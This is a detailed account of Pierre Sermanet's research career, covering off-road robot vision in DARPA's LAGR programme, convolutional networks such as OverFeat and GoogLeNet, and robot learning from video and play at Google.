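# Pierre Sermanet's career and research, from New York University to Google DeepMind and UMA

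## Early training and the DARPA off-road robot project

Pierre Sermanet is a robotics and machine-learning researcher who has worked on off-road navigation, image recognition, robots that learn from video and play, and written safety rules for robots. He earned his doctorate at New York University (NYU) under Yann LeCun, who has developed convolutional networks since 1988. The computer-science bibliography dblp dates his thesis to 2014. He then spent about a decade at Google, first in the Google Brain research group and then in Google DeepMind, after Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023. In 2025 he co-founded UMA, a humanoid robot company in Paris, where he is chief science officer.

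Four terms recur in Sermanet's work. A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image, so a filter for vertical edges can detect them anywhere. Self-supervised learning uses labels that come from the data or another sensor rather than from human annotators. Roboticists often use the term more narrowly for a robot that collects the correct answers on its own, as *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry* (2018) explains. A policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot observes into its next action. LeCun's lecture slides *Learning Deep Hierarchies of Visual Features* give a simple example from 2005, a convolutional network trained on recordings of a human driver to turn a pair of camera images into a steering angle. The robot it steered avoided obstacles at 2 metres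 a second, according to *Off road obstacle avoidance through end to end learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. It was not used in the off-road project, and Sermanet began working with it later, at Google.

Sermanet's first robot on record competed in 2004 at Eurobot, a robot contest whose game that year was a version of rugby. He, Philippe Rambert and Jean-Baptiste Mouret wrote the computer vision, navigation and behaviours for the Evolutek team's entry.

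### The LAGR programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) program from 2005 to 2008. The program aimed to use learning to improve outdoor navigation from cameras alone. Hadsell counts ten research participants in her 2008 NYU dissertation, *Learning Long-Range Vision for an Offroad Robot*, while LeCun counts eight in his slides. Every team received the same robot from Carnegie Mellon University and could change only the software. The robot weighed 109 kilograms, drove at up to 1.3 metres a second (a fast walk) and carried two pairs of stereo cameras, a GPS receiver, motion sensors and a bumper, but no laser scanner.

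Each month a government team tested the teams' software on terrain they had never seen. It loaded each entry onto a robot, set a GPS goal up to 200 metres away and usually out of sight, and gave the robot three attempts, letting it use whatever it had stored from earlier runs. Carnegie Mellon supplied reference software called the Baseline, and by the midpoint of the programme DARPA required teams to beat it by a factor of two.

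LeCun and Urs Muller of Net-Scale Technologies in Morganville, New Jersey, jointly led one entry. Raia Hadsell, then LeCun's doctoral student, wrote her dissertation on its long-range vision. Sermanet says the team worked from 2004 to 2008, but those dates do not show when he joined. He was a member by 2007, when Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues published *Online Learning for Offroad Robots*. The team's papers list him under both NYU and Net-Scale.

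Learning contributed almost nothing to the team's early success. NYU's project page describes a first version, used from February 2006, that built a 15-metre map from stereo and kept it between runs. It drove 2.5 times as fast as the Baseline. In a government test that month, its three runs took 5:10, 2:55 and 2:29 minutes, and the last was the fastest by any team.

A second version followed that summer, with a long-range obstacle detector that learned while the robot drove. The detector worked very well, but the robot as a whole disappointed its makers. Vision now delayed the controls by up to half a second, so the robot ran into things before it could turn. Much of Sermanet's work on the project addressed this problem.

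### How the robot learned to classify distant ground

Stereo vision estimates an object's distance from how much its position shifts between the images from two side-by-side cameras. The shift shrinks with distance, and on this robot the estimates degraded quickly beyond 7 to 10 metres. Tall grass, deep shadow and glare could prevent the system from matching the two images at any range. A robot with only stereo vision therefore drove into dead ends that a person would have noticed from the start line.

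The remedy, known as near-to-far learning, uses data from the reliable sensor to train the system to interpret data from the unreliable one. In the final version, which ran from November 2007, each cycle began with a cloud of 3-D points from stereo cameras. The software fitted a plane to the ground by choosing the candidate best supported by a sample of points, and it treated points well above the plane as obstacles. Natural ground is seldom one plane, and a distant hillside can look like a wall, so the software fitted up to three planes. Following rules of thumb from Hadsell's dissertation, it also counted two kinds of patches as ground: very even patches somewhat above the plane, which were probably drivable slopes, and uneven patches close to the plane, which might be tall grass.

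Each image patch within about 12 metres then received one of five labels: super-ground (nothing but ground), ground, footline, obstacle or super-obstacle. The footline, where an obstacle meets the ground, matters because a ground point's height in the image indicates its distance, while a treetop's height does not.

A classifier trained only on nearby trees will do badly on distant ones, which cover fewer pixels. The software therefore levelled the horizon and divided the image into seven bands by distance. It shrank the nearest band (4 to 11 metres) by a factor of 6.7 and left the farthest (112 metres and beyond) at full resolution, so a tree was about the same height in pixels whichever band it was in.

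The convolutional network then used two layers of filters to turn each window of 12 by 25 pixels into a list of 100 numbers. The team trained these filters beforehand on recorded drives; one version used 500,000 labelled samples from 130 log files. During a run, the filters stayed fixed and only the last layer, a simple classifier over the five labels, kept learning. On every frame, it adjusted its weights to fit the stereo labels and examples stored from the last few frames, then classified the entire image. This division let the robot adapt to a new park from very few examples.

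The second and third versions reached 30 to 35 metres in this way. *Learning long‐range vision for autonomous off‐road driving* (Hadsell et al., 2009) reports that the final version classified accurately up to the horizon. Sermanet co-wrote the paper, one of two the team published in the *Journal of Field Robotics* that year. The classifier ran at about one frame per second and made mistakes. In one published example, it correctly marked a building, a tree line and grass but mistook a car park for an obstacle.

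To compare ways of training the filters, the team also measured error rates on hand-labelled frames from seven settings, including forest trails, dry woods and open lawn. Hadsell concluded that filters for natural scenes need unsupervised or weakly supervised training, with little or no human labelling.

### A fast module and a slow one

Sermanet is first author of the other 2009 paper, *A Multi-Range Architecture for Collision-Free Off-Road Robot Navigation*, which deals with the driving. He, Hadsell and colleagues first measured how much delay harmed the robot's driving. They set up a course in a New Jersey picnic area with eight trees, two tables and two barrels, one of them 3 metres from the start, and artificially slowed the control loop while leaving the vision unchanged. The robot did clearly best at 360 milliseconds per loop. It usually hit the first barrel at 510 and 660, and crashed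 repeatedly at 960. Collisions rose roughly in line with the delay.

They therefore split the system in two. A fast module ran plain stereo on images of 160 by 120 pixels and mapped only the nearest 5 metres. A slow module ran the convolutional network on images of 512 by 384 pixels and planned the route to the goal. In timings taken partway through the programme, camera data was 190 milliseconds old when the software received it. Commands from the fast module reached the motors 250 milliseconds after the camera captured the image, and commands from the slow module took 700 milliseconds.

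Suppose the robot rounds a bush at 1.3 metres a second and a barrel comes into view 1.2 metres ahead of its bumper. The slow module is still processing an image taken before the robot rounded the bush, and its current plan leads through the barrel. With that module alone, at least 700 milliseconds pass between the first image of the barrel and a new command, and the robot covers 0.91 metres in that time. Stopping from full speed takes about a second, which adds 0.65 metres if the robot brakes steadily. It would need 1.56 metres in total, so it hits the barrel. With the fast module, the robot reacts after 0.33 metres and could stop after 0.98, about 20 centimetres short of the barrel.

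In practice the robot would steer round the barrel and still use the slow module's old plan, because a second's delay matters little for ground 50 metres away. The slow module computes the easiest route to the goal from every cell of its map, not just from the robot's position. For points on a circle 5 metres from the robot, the fast planner adds the difficulty of reaching each point without touching the barrel to the difficulty of the remaining route, then chooses the point with the lowest total.

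The team tested the split on a course with an obstacle near the start and, further on, a dead end of hay bales deeper than the fast module's range. They tested each arrangement five times.

| Arrangement | Delay, sensor to motor | Time to goal | Crashes per run | Dead-end entries per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast module only | 280 ms | 26.2 s | 0 | 1 |
| Both in parallel | 300 ms | 19.0 s | 0.2 | 0.2 |
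| Both in series | 650 ms | 32.1 s | 1.4 | 0 |

The parallel arrangement was the quickest, but it had one crash and one wrong turn in five runs. The convolutional network was not yet mature enough for this test, so a slower stereo program with larger images was used instead. The result therefore supports the split but is not evidence for or against the learned vision.

### The hyperbolic-polar map

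Long-range vision also upset the map. An obstacle that one frame placed at 25 metres could jump to 35 in the next, and on a grid of equal squares it left a smear. Sermanet and his colleagues gave the map cells that grow with the uncertainty. Their hyperbolic-polar map is a disc around the robot with 400 directions and 150 rings. The inner 75 rings are 20 centimetres wide and reach about 15 metres. Beyond that, with the settings from the government tests of January 2008, ring number *k* begins at a radius of

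r(k) = 15.26 / (1 − 0.97k/75) metres.

The ring that begins at 32 metres is about 0.9 metres wide, and the one at 96 metres is about 8 metres wide. The formula follows the geometry of a camera 1 metre above flat ground, where each equal step up the image covers more terrain than the last. A distance error of a few metres far away therefore stays within a cell or two. Three more rings would have extended the map to infinity, but Sermanet and colleagues considered it accurate only to 100 metres.

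Each cell accumulates the classifier's confidence in each of the five labels over many frames. Before planning, the software computes a weighted sum of these totals, with weights from −1.0 for super-ground to 1.8 for a footline, and divides it by the sum of the totals plus a constant. The constant keeps the score of a cell with little evidence near zero, which means "unknown", so a single bad frame cannot block a path.

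A map centred on the robot also depends on knowing which way the robot faces, and wheel measurements become unreliable when the wheels slip on loose ground. The system tracked six small patches of scenery near the horizon and used their sideways motion to estimate how far the robot had turned. This took 8 to 9 milliseconds per frame, compared with 153 to 266 for a method that tracked the robot's complete motion, which left more processor time for obstacle detection.

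### The manoeuvre dictionary

A 109-kilogram robot does not turn the instant its wheels receive a command. At full speed the left wheel needed about 1.6 seconds to go into reverse for a hard left turn. Engineers usually capture such behaviour in equations of motion. Sermanet, Marco Scoffier, Chris Crudele, Muller and LeCun proposed in 2008 to record it instead, while an operator "plays" with the robot and tries every kind of move. (Sermanet returned to play as a source of training data at Google.)

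The software logged position, wheel speeds and commands 20 times a second. Whenever the robot had covered 2.5 metres from an earlier point, the software stored the commands in between as a manoeuvre, indexed by the starting speed of each wheel and the direction of the end point. Ten speed steps per wheel and 160 directions gave 16,000 slots, and each slot kept the fastest manoeuvre so far. Two hours of human driving filled 15 per cent of the slots, which was enough for the robot to drive well. Eighteen hours of human and autonomous driving filled 64 per cent.

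As it drove, the robot read its wheel speeds, looked up the manoeuvres possible from that state, discarded those that crossed an obstacle and started the best-scoring one that remained. It chose again every 100 to 250 milliseconds, so it seldom finished a manoeuvre. In early versions, the robot's tail hit obstacles on tight turns because the planner treated the robot as having no length. Checking the path of one extra point near the tail fixed this.

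The team compared the dictionary with its earlier steering method on five 30-metre courses of buckets, keeping the rest of the system the same. Neither method hit anything on the two easy courses. On a course with three walls of buckets, the old method averaged 3 hits and 36.5 seconds, while the dictionary averaged no hits and 18 seconds. On a slalom, the old method hit 11 buckets and took 56 seconds, while the dictionary hit none and took 26. The team could not score the old method on the hardest course because it kept knocking down the layout, but the dictionary finished in 24 seconds without contact. Each figure is based on only one to three runs, though a gap of 11 hits to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

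### Trials of the complete system

There is less evidence for the performance of the whole robot. Sermanet and colleagues concede that their complete runs "only count handfuls", which they attribute to a tight schedule, flat batteries, failing disks and the weather. At Sandy Hook, on the New Jersey coast, the full system averaged 113.9 seconds over two runs, while the Baseline averaged 364.6 seconds and had to be rescued from bushes twice. At a park in Holmdel, with one run each, the full system took 254.2 seconds and the Baseline took 503.8 seconds and had to be rescued from tall grass. The Baseline was also a weak comparison by then, because it represented the state of the art of late 2004.

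It is less clear how much of the gain came from the convolutional network. At Sandy Hook, the team ran the robot once with long-range vision switched off, and it finished in 123.7 seconds, also without help. The full system took 108.7 and 119.0 seconds in its two runs, so long-range vision saved about 10 seconds on average, no more than the difference between those two runs. Most of the advantage over the Baseline on that course therefore came from the quick short-range driving. The Holmdel test gives better evidence for the value of long-range vision. The full system detected the edge of the tall grass from the start and went around it, while the Baseline turned away only on reaching it. However, the team reported no run there with long-range vision off.

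## Convolutional networks for image recognition, from EBLearn to GoogLeNet

EBLearn is an open-source C++ library for building and training convolutional networks. It came from the same NYU laboratory as the off-road robot's vision, and *libeblearn tutorial*, by Sermanet and LeCun, includes LAGR among the library's applications. LeCun, Sermanet and colleagues (2008) had listed it in a software directory by October 2008. Sermanet, Koray Kavukcuoglu and LeCun described the library in *EBLearn* (2009). Kavukcuoglu had also worked on the robot.

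EBLearn stands for energy-based learning. An energy-based model assigns a single number, the energy, to each combination of input and answer, and training makes the energy of correct answers lower than that of wrong ones. A user joins ready-made modules, such as a layer of filters, to a function that measures the error. The library then computes most of the derivatives needed to adjust the weights.

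The EBLearn project page describes programs that let users train a network from a plain configuration file and run it on live camera images without writing any C++. SRI International used the library to detect and track pedestrians from two moving ground robots, and Siemens used it for image analysis in pathology. Sermanet used EBLearn for his next three papers on recognition.

### Connections that skip layers

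In an ordinary convolutional network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Later layers respond to large shapes but lose fine detail, because the network gradually shrinks the image. In all three papers, Sermanet and his co-authors also sent the first stage's output straight to the classifier. A pedestrian detector can then use both a person's outline and details of the face.

Sermanet and LeCun first entered a convolutional network in a 2011 contest to recognise German road signs (GTSRB), where it came second. They described the network in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (2011). In GTSRB's *Results*, the organisers' table for the final data, it classified 98.31 per cent of signs correctly, compared with 99.46 per cent for a committee of convolutional networks from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA and 98.84 per cent for human test subjects.

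Sermanet next worked on reading digits from photographs of house numbers. *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to House Numbers Digit Classification* (Sermanet, Chintala and LeCun, 2012) reported 94.85 per cent accuracy, compared with an earlier best of 90.6 per cent and human accuracy of 98 per cent. Soumith Chintala, also at NYU, worked on EBLearn too.

*Pedestrian Detection with Unsupervised Multi-Stage Feature Learning* (Sermanet, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2012) combined the skip connections with filters trained first on unlabelled images. Together the two changes cut the error on the INRIA test set from 23.39 to 10.55 per cent. The error is the share of large pedestrians missed, averaged over settings that allow up to one false alarm per image. Two rival systems did slightly better on that set, and the network was poor at finding small, distant people, probably because it relied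 on fine detail.

On their own, the skip connections cut the error by 54 per cent for traffic signs, 26 per cent for pedestrians and only 3 per cent for house numbers. Sermanet and his co-authors suggest that the gain depends on how much texture an object has and how much its details differ in scale, and plain digits have little of either.

### OverFeat: scanning an image in one pass

By then the field's main contest was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which had 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won it in 2012 with a large convolutional network, but they did not publish how it located objects. *OverFeat* (2013) gave the first clear account of how to locate objects in ImageNet photographs with a convolutional network. Sermanet wrote it with his NYU colleagues David Eigen, Xiang Zhang, Michael Mathieu,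 Rob Fergus and LeCun.

The 2013 contest had three tasks. In classification, a system has five guesses to name the main object in an image. In localisation, each guess also needs a box around the object. The guess counts only if the label is right and the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 50 per cent, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. In detection, the system must draw a box around every object from 200 categories, in images that may contain many such objects or none, and false alarms lower the score.

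OverFeat uses one network design for classification, localization and detection. Its lower layers, trained first on classification, turn an image into a map of features. One set of final layers uses that map to identify the object, and another uses it to predict its bounding box.

An object can be anywhere in a photograph and of any size, so the system has to examine many windows. The network applies the same filters at every position, so one pass over the whole image can compute each filter response once and use it for every window that contains it. Running the network separately on each window would repeat most of the calculations, because neighbouring windows overlap heavily.

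The paper illustrates this with a toy network that takes an input of 14 by 14 pixels. Its 5 by 5 filters fit at 10 by 10 positions. Pooling then keeps one value from each 2 by 2 block, which leaves a 5 by 5 map. The classifier acts as another 5 by 5 filter, so it fits in one position and gives one output.

With a 16 by 16 input, the filters fit at 12 by 12 positions, pooling reduces the result to a 6 by 6 map, and the classifier fits at 2 by 2 positions. The four outputs correspond to four overlapping windows of 14 by 14 pixels, spaced two pixels apart. Cropping the windows and processing each separately would apply the first filters at 4 × 100 = 400 positions, while the single pass applies them at 144. Only the classifier takes the same amount of computation either way.

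The real network has windows of 221 by 221 pixels and shrinks the image 36-fold in each direction, so its outputs would be 36 pixels apart, and an object that fell between two windows would be poorly aligned with both. Sermanet and colleagues reduced the spacing to 12 pixels by repeating the last pooling step at nine slightly shifted positions, and they ran the network on six sizes of each image. The output sizes they list add up to 1,575 window positions per image, compared with the ten crops that Krizhevsky's team averaged. The whole process took about two seconds per image on a graphics processor of the time. The finer spacing by itself barely improved classification, lowering the error at one image size from 17.12 to 16.97 per cent. Using all six sizes lowered it to 16.27 per cent.

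### Predicting and merging boxes

To locate objects, the team kept the feature layers fixed and replaced the classifier with a regression network. This network outputs four numbers, one for each edge of the box around the object, measured relative to the window. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true edges. It skips windows that overlap the object's box by less than half, since other windows show that object better. The trained network can predict a box around a whole dog from a window that contains only its head.

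The team also tried a separate final layer for each of the 1,000 categories. This gave 44.1 per cent error, against 31.3 per cent with a single shared layer, perhaps because each category had few training images with boxes.

Many windows produce boxes for the same object. Detectors usually keep the box with the highest score and delete those that overlap it, as Sermanet's pedestrian detector did. OverFeat merges the boxes instead. It collects the boxes for the highest-scoring categories at every image size and finds the two that match best, based on the distance between their centres and the area they share. It replaces that pair with their average and repeats the step until no pair matches well enough. Each merged box receives the combined confidence of the windows that produced it.

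In one published example, the network drew boxes labelled bear, turtle and whale on a picture of a bear. The bear boxes had a confidence of about 0.5 at each image size and lay close together, so they merged into one box with very high confidence. The turtle and whale boxes never exceeded 0.12 and did not line up, so they fell below the threshold.

Pooling the evidence in this way reduced the localisation error on validation images from 40 per cent with a single central crop to 31.5 per cent with all windows at two image sizes. Using four sizes reduced it to 30.0 per cent.

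### ImageNet 2013 and the comparison with R-CNN

OverFeat won the localisation task but neither of the other two. The team kept improving the system after the contest, so its later scores are not contest results.

| Task | Measure | Contest entry | After the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Error, five guesses | 14.2% (5th of 18) | 13.6% |
| Localisation | Error, five guesses | 29.9% (1st) | – |
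| Detection | Mean average precision | 19.4% (3rd) | 24.3% |

Mean average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the objects in each category and raises fewer false alarms. The winning detection entry scored 22.6 per cent. OverFeat passed that score only after the contest, with longer training and lower-resolution views of the surroundings as extra input. In classification, the best entry trained only on the contest's data had an error rate of 11.7 per cent, well below that of even the later version of OverFeat.

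Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) soon beat OverFeat's detection record with R-CNN, introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. Before any network runs, a separate program groups pixels by cues such as colour and suggests about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. R-CNN then stretches each region to 227 by 227 pixels, runs a convolutional network on it and scores the result for every category.

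On the 2013 detection test, R-CNN scored 31.4 per cent, against 24.3 for the improved OverFeat and 19.4 for the version of OverFeat entered in the contest. OverFeat was about nine times faster, because R-CNN processed each region separately and repeated calculations where regions overlapped. The region proposals may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Before Girshick and colleagues retrained their network for detection, R-CNN scored 24.1 per cent on validation images, about level with OverFeat. Retraining raised that to 29.7, and correcting the boxes raised it to 31.0.

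Newer detectors have since superseded both methods. By 2014 the winning score on the ImageNet detection task was already 43.9 per cent.

### Apple's face detector

Sermanet states that Apple has used OverFeat for face detection on iPhones. Apple makes the weaker claim that its engineers, who began work on a deep-learning face detector in 2014, based their initial architecture on "some of the insights from the OverFeat paper". Like OverFeat, that design scanned a whole image in one pass and predicted both a box and a category, in this case face or no face.

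Most of the networks that were accurate enough had more than 20 layers, too many to fit in a phone's memory. Apple's engineers therefore trained a smaller "student" network, which runs on the phone, to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Apple took ideas from OverFeat, but nothing in its account indicates that an iPhone ever ran the OverFeat network itself.

### The move to Google and GoogLeNet

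The NYU team released OverFeat's trained network so that others could use its features. Sermanet won a 2014 contest on the website Kaggle to tell dogs from cats in photographs, and he says most of the top entries were built on OverFeat. He completed his doctorate the same year. His papers give only a rough date for his move to Google. The OverFeat paper of December 2013 lists him at NYU, and the GoogLeNet paper of September 2014 lists him at Google.

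*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network named in tribute to LeCun's early network LeNet-5. Sermanet is fourth of the nine authors, seven of whom were at Google. The design began as a study by the first author, Christian Szegedy, and the paper does not describe the other authors' individual contributions.

Details in an image come in different sizes, but each layer of an ordinary network uses a single filter size. GoogLeNet's building block, the Inception module, applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling step in parallel, then stacks their outputs as input to the next module. The network contains nine of these modules.

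Large filters require many multiplications when the input has many channels, or feature maps. The Inception module therefore first uses 1 by 1 filters, which combine the channels at each position into fewer channels. In the first Inception module, the input has 192 channels and the 5 by 5 filters produce 32. Applying the 5 by 5 filters directly would take 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 multiplications at each position. Reducing the 192 channels to 16 first takes 3,072 multiplications, and applying the 5 by 5 filters to the result takes 12,800. The total is 15,872, about a tenth as many.

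These savings let the team build a deeper network than Krizhevsky's with a twelfth as many parameters. It won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet contest with an error of 6.67 per cent, ahead of VGG at 7.32. The entry lowered its error by averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. A single network using one crop had an error of 10.07 per cent, still better than the 2013 winner's 11.7. Szegedy and colleagues had theoretical reasons for the module's design, but they caution that these may not explain why it works.

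GoogLeNet also won the detection task, scoring 43.9 per cent with a combination of six networks. The team's entry proposed regions first, as R-CNN did, and then used GoogLeNet to classify them, so less than a year after OverFeat, Sermanet was on a team using the rival method. Another team, Deep Insight, had the best score for a single network, 40.2 per cent.

### Learning where to look

Sermanet's next paper returned to the problem of finding the useful part of an image, this time without bounding boxes in the training data. *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization* (Sermanet, Frome and Real, 2014), presented at a workshop in 2015, describes a model that distinguishes 120 breeds of dog. The model starts with a coarse view of the photograph, selects a point to examine, and then takes up to three glimpses, each sharp at the centre and blurred further out. A version of GoogLeNet processes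 each glimpse. The model learned to direct its glimpses at faces and fur, but when a picture contained two dogs, it often directed them at the gap between the two.

With three glimpses, the model identified 76.8 per cent of the dogs, compared with 75.5 per cent for GoogLeNet on the full image. It reached 76.3 per cent with a single glimpse, so the two extra glimpses added only half a percentage point. Sermanet and colleagues trained the model to choose where to look partly with a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that makes choices more likely when they lead to reward.

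## Robot learning at Google from video, play and language

Sermanet moved from image research to robotics while he was at Google Brain. Vincent Vanhoucke, one of his co-authors on GoogLeNet, founded Google's robotics research team, according to Vanhoucke's Google Research staff profile. An early member list on Google Research's *Robotics* page includes Sermanet, Vanhoucke, Sergey Levine and Jonathan Tompson. Sermanet's first robotics paper from Google dates from December 2016. The team became part of Google DeepMind in the 2023 merger, and Vanhoucke was senior director for robotics there before he left for Waymo, the driverless-car company.

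Five colleagues recur in his papers from these years. Corey Lynch, who began in Google Brain's residency programme, co-wrote the main papers on video, play and language. Levine joined Google in 2015 and also teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Yevgen Chebotar, then at the University of Southern California, had developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm used by the pouring robot described below. Tompson and Debidatta Dwibedi worked with Sermanet and Lynch on a 2018 extension of the video method. Tompson also worked on the play research, and Dwibedi on RoboVQA.

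### Rewards from a dozen videos

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and someone has to work out how to measure it. An engineer can detect a door opening with a motion sensor on the handle, but pouring a drink is much harder to measure. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016), Sermanet, Xu and Levine derived the reward from about a dozen smartphone videos of each task.

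Their method uses a successor of GoogLeNet, already trained on ImageNet, to turn each frame into more than a million feature values. A program divides each video into steps so that the frames within a step are as alike as possible. When it divided pouring videos into two steps, the cut usually fell when the glass was about half full. A separate simple classifier then learns to recognise each step. The reward is the sum of the classifiers' outputs for every step except the first, with each step weighted twice as heavily as the one before it. The robot therefore gets some reward for partial progress and most of it for finishing.

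On test videos with two steps, the classifiers' output overlapped with human-marked steps by 75.0 per cent for doors and 69.2 per cent for pouring, about twice the score of random guessing. With three steps the overlap fell to 53.6 and 49.6 per cent. In one video the reward stayed flat while the glass filled, probably because a clear glass of clear liquid looks much like an empty one.

Only the door-opening reward was used on a real robot. A person first taught the arm a motion by guiding it by hand, and this motion opened the door about one time in ten. After 11 rounds of ten attempts, the arm opened the door consistently, and it learned about as fast as an arm rewarded by a sensor on the handle. This also worked when the reward came only from videos of human hands. The videos replaced the sensor, but the robot still needed a rough demonstration of the movement. The method also required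 a fixed camera viewpoint, which Sermanet's next method did not.

### Time-Contrastive Networks

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a sentence, with similar items getting similar lists. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) trained a network to give each video frame an embedding of 32 numbers. The goal was for frames showing the same stage of an action to have similar embeddings, even when they came from different cameras.

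Two smartphones film the same scene. In the pouring videos, one recorded the pourer's own view and the other moved around freely, while an app kept the recordings synchronised. Training uses three frames at a time:

- the anchor, a frame from one phone;
- the positive, the frame from the other phone at the same instant;
- the negative, a frame from a different moment of the same sequence.

Training pulls the positive towards the anchor and pushes the negative away. If f(x) is the embedding of frame x, the triplet loss for anchor a, positive p and negative n is

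loss = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.2).

The double bars denote the distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero when the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin, 0.2.

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers instead of 32, with the anchor at (0.5, 0.5), the positive at (0.8, 0.1) and the negative at (0.6, 0.8). The squared distance from the anchor is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 to the positive and 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 to the negative. The loss is 0.25 − 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.35, so the network must change. If training moves the positive to (0.6, 0.4) and the negative to (0.2, 0.9), the squared distances become 0.02 and 0.25. The sum is then 0.02 − 0.25 + 0.2 = −0.03, which is below zero, so the loss is zero.

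The anchor can look very different from the positive and nearly identical to the negative, which may be only moments apart from it in a similar view. To match the anchor with the positive rather than the negative, the network has to ignore the background, lighting and camera angle and encode what changes with time, such as the tilt of the bottle or the level in the cup, without labels for any of these.

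The team trained one such network on 133 pouring clips, totalling about 11 minutes. To test it, they matched each frame of one video to its nearest neighbour in another and checked whether the two agreed on five points, such as whether liquid was flowing. The network was wrong 21.4 per cent of the time, compared with 24.3 per cent for a version trained on single camera views and 54.2 per cent for frames picked at random. Unmodified ImageNet features were hardly better than chance, at 51.9 per cent. The 2016 rewards had relied on similar features, but used a trained classifier to pick out the useful ones.

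### Pouring from one demonstration

The embedding also supplies a reward. At each moment the software measures the distance d between the embedding of the robot's camera image and that of the matching frame in a human demonstration. The reward is

R = −αd² − β√(γ + d²),

where α and β are weights set by trial and γ is a small constant. The first term dominates when the robot is far from the demonstration and the second when it is close. With both weights at 1 and γ negligible, reducing d from 2 to 1 raises the reward from −6 to −2, and three of those four points come from the first term. Reducing d from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from −0.24 to −0.11, and most of that gain comes from the second term, so the robot still has a reason to refine its movement.

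For the real pouring task, the team trained the embedding on about an hour of video. A third showed people pouring, a third showed them handling cups in other ways, and a third showed robot arms. The robot, a KUKA arm with seven joints, then received a single video of a person pouring liquid and had to pour beads. It started with random movements, missed the cup and spilled most of the beads. After ten rounds of ten attempts each, it poured consistently, though Sermanet has also given the figure as nine rounds. With a different demonstration video, it took 20 rounds. The arm did not learn the task with any of the other embeddings, including the one trained on single views of the same footage. In simulation, another arm learned to move plates between dish racks in ten rounds.

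Besides the "one demonstration", the method needed an hour of related footage, 100 attempts on the robot and a separate embedding for each task. By 2026, more of the training was done beforehand. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 193,462 robot recordings and several thousand human videos. It then learned a new skill from one human video in 29 seconds on average, without practice, and succeeded in 62 per cent of trials.

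### Imitating human poses

Sermanet and his colleagues also used the method to make a Fetch robot copy a person's posture. They trained an embedding on videos of people and robots moving. The robot then learned to predict its own joint positions from pictures of itself. Since the embedding placed humans and robots in similar poses close together, the same predictor could take a picture of a person and output joint positions for the robot. When the person crouched, the robot lowered its torso, although no one had specified that the two movements correspond.

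The measured gain was modest. The average joint error, as a share of each joint's range, was 32.1 per cent for the network trained without human labels, 33.4 per cent for one trained on human-labelled poses and 42.4 per cent for random joint positions. The error for the shoulder's sideways rotation was higher than with random positions. The test is rough because the reference poses came from people imitating the robot, each in a different way. Sermanet and colleagues consider their videos better evidence than the numbers.

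A single frame cannot show how fast something is moving, so in 2018 Dwibedi, Tompson, Lynch and Sermanet embedded several frames together, which captured speed as well as position.

### Learning from play

Play data are recordings of a person operating a robot freely, with no task set in advance. Sermanet had used the idea for driving in the manoeuvre dictionary of 2008. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a robot arm in a simulated room, facing a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, three buttons and a block. People controlled the arm through virtual reality.

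The usual alternative is to record demonstrations of one task at a time, resetting the scene before each one and labelling the result. Play needs no resetting or labels, so it is easier to collect. It is also more varied. People know that buttons are for pressing and drawers for opening, and they try several ways of doing each. In 90 minutes, play covered 4.2 times as many distinct arrangements of the objects as demonstrations of 18 tasks, and 14.4 times as many as random movements.

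The software creates training examples by taking any stretch of one or two seconds of play and treating its last frame as the goal. If the drawer is shut in the first frame and open in the last, the recorded actions are an example of how to open it. The example is valid even though the operator may have had something else in mind, because the actions did lead to that last frame. Overlapping stretches turn seven hours of play into about 10 million examples. The method is self-supervised and uses no reward or reinforcement learning.

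One difficulty remains. There may be many ways to get from the same start to the same goal. A person can place a ball in a cup, toss it in or bounce it in, and a policy trained on all three at once receives contradictory instructions. Lynch and colleagues therefore added a latent plan, a list of numbers that represents the way of reaching the goal. Three networks learn together:

- Plan recognition sees the whole stretch and encodes what the person did as a plan.
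- Plan proposal sees only the first and last frames and outputs a range of plausible plans.
- The policy receives the current state, the goal and one plan, and predicts the person's next action.

The training objective is

L = L_action + β · KL(recognised plan ‖ proposed plans).

The first term penalises wrong actions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the proposed distribution of plans is from the recognised one, and β sets its weight. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5 and their centres are 1.0 apart, the divergence is 1.0² / (2 × 0.5²) = 2. If the centres are 0.2 apart, it falls to 0.08. The proposal network thus learns to suggest plans that people used. The robot operates without the recognition network, which needs a finished recording. Given a goal, it draws a new plan from the proposals about once a second and acts 30 times a second.

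A single policy trained on play completed 85.5 per cent of attempts at the 18 test tasks, while 18 separate policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3 per cent. The play policy had up to three hours of recordings, compared with 90 minutes of demonstrations for the separate policies. With only 30 minutes of play, a third of the demonstration time, it scored 71.8 per cent, about the same as the separate policies.

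Play-trained policies also coped better when the arm started from an unusual position, and they tried again after a failure. One closed the sliding door on its third attempt. Lynch and colleagues suggest that this comes from mistakes in the play data, because a player who drops a block picks it up again, whereas curated demonstrations would leave out the drop. All these tests took place in the simulated room used for training, and the policies with the success rates above received the exact position of every object.

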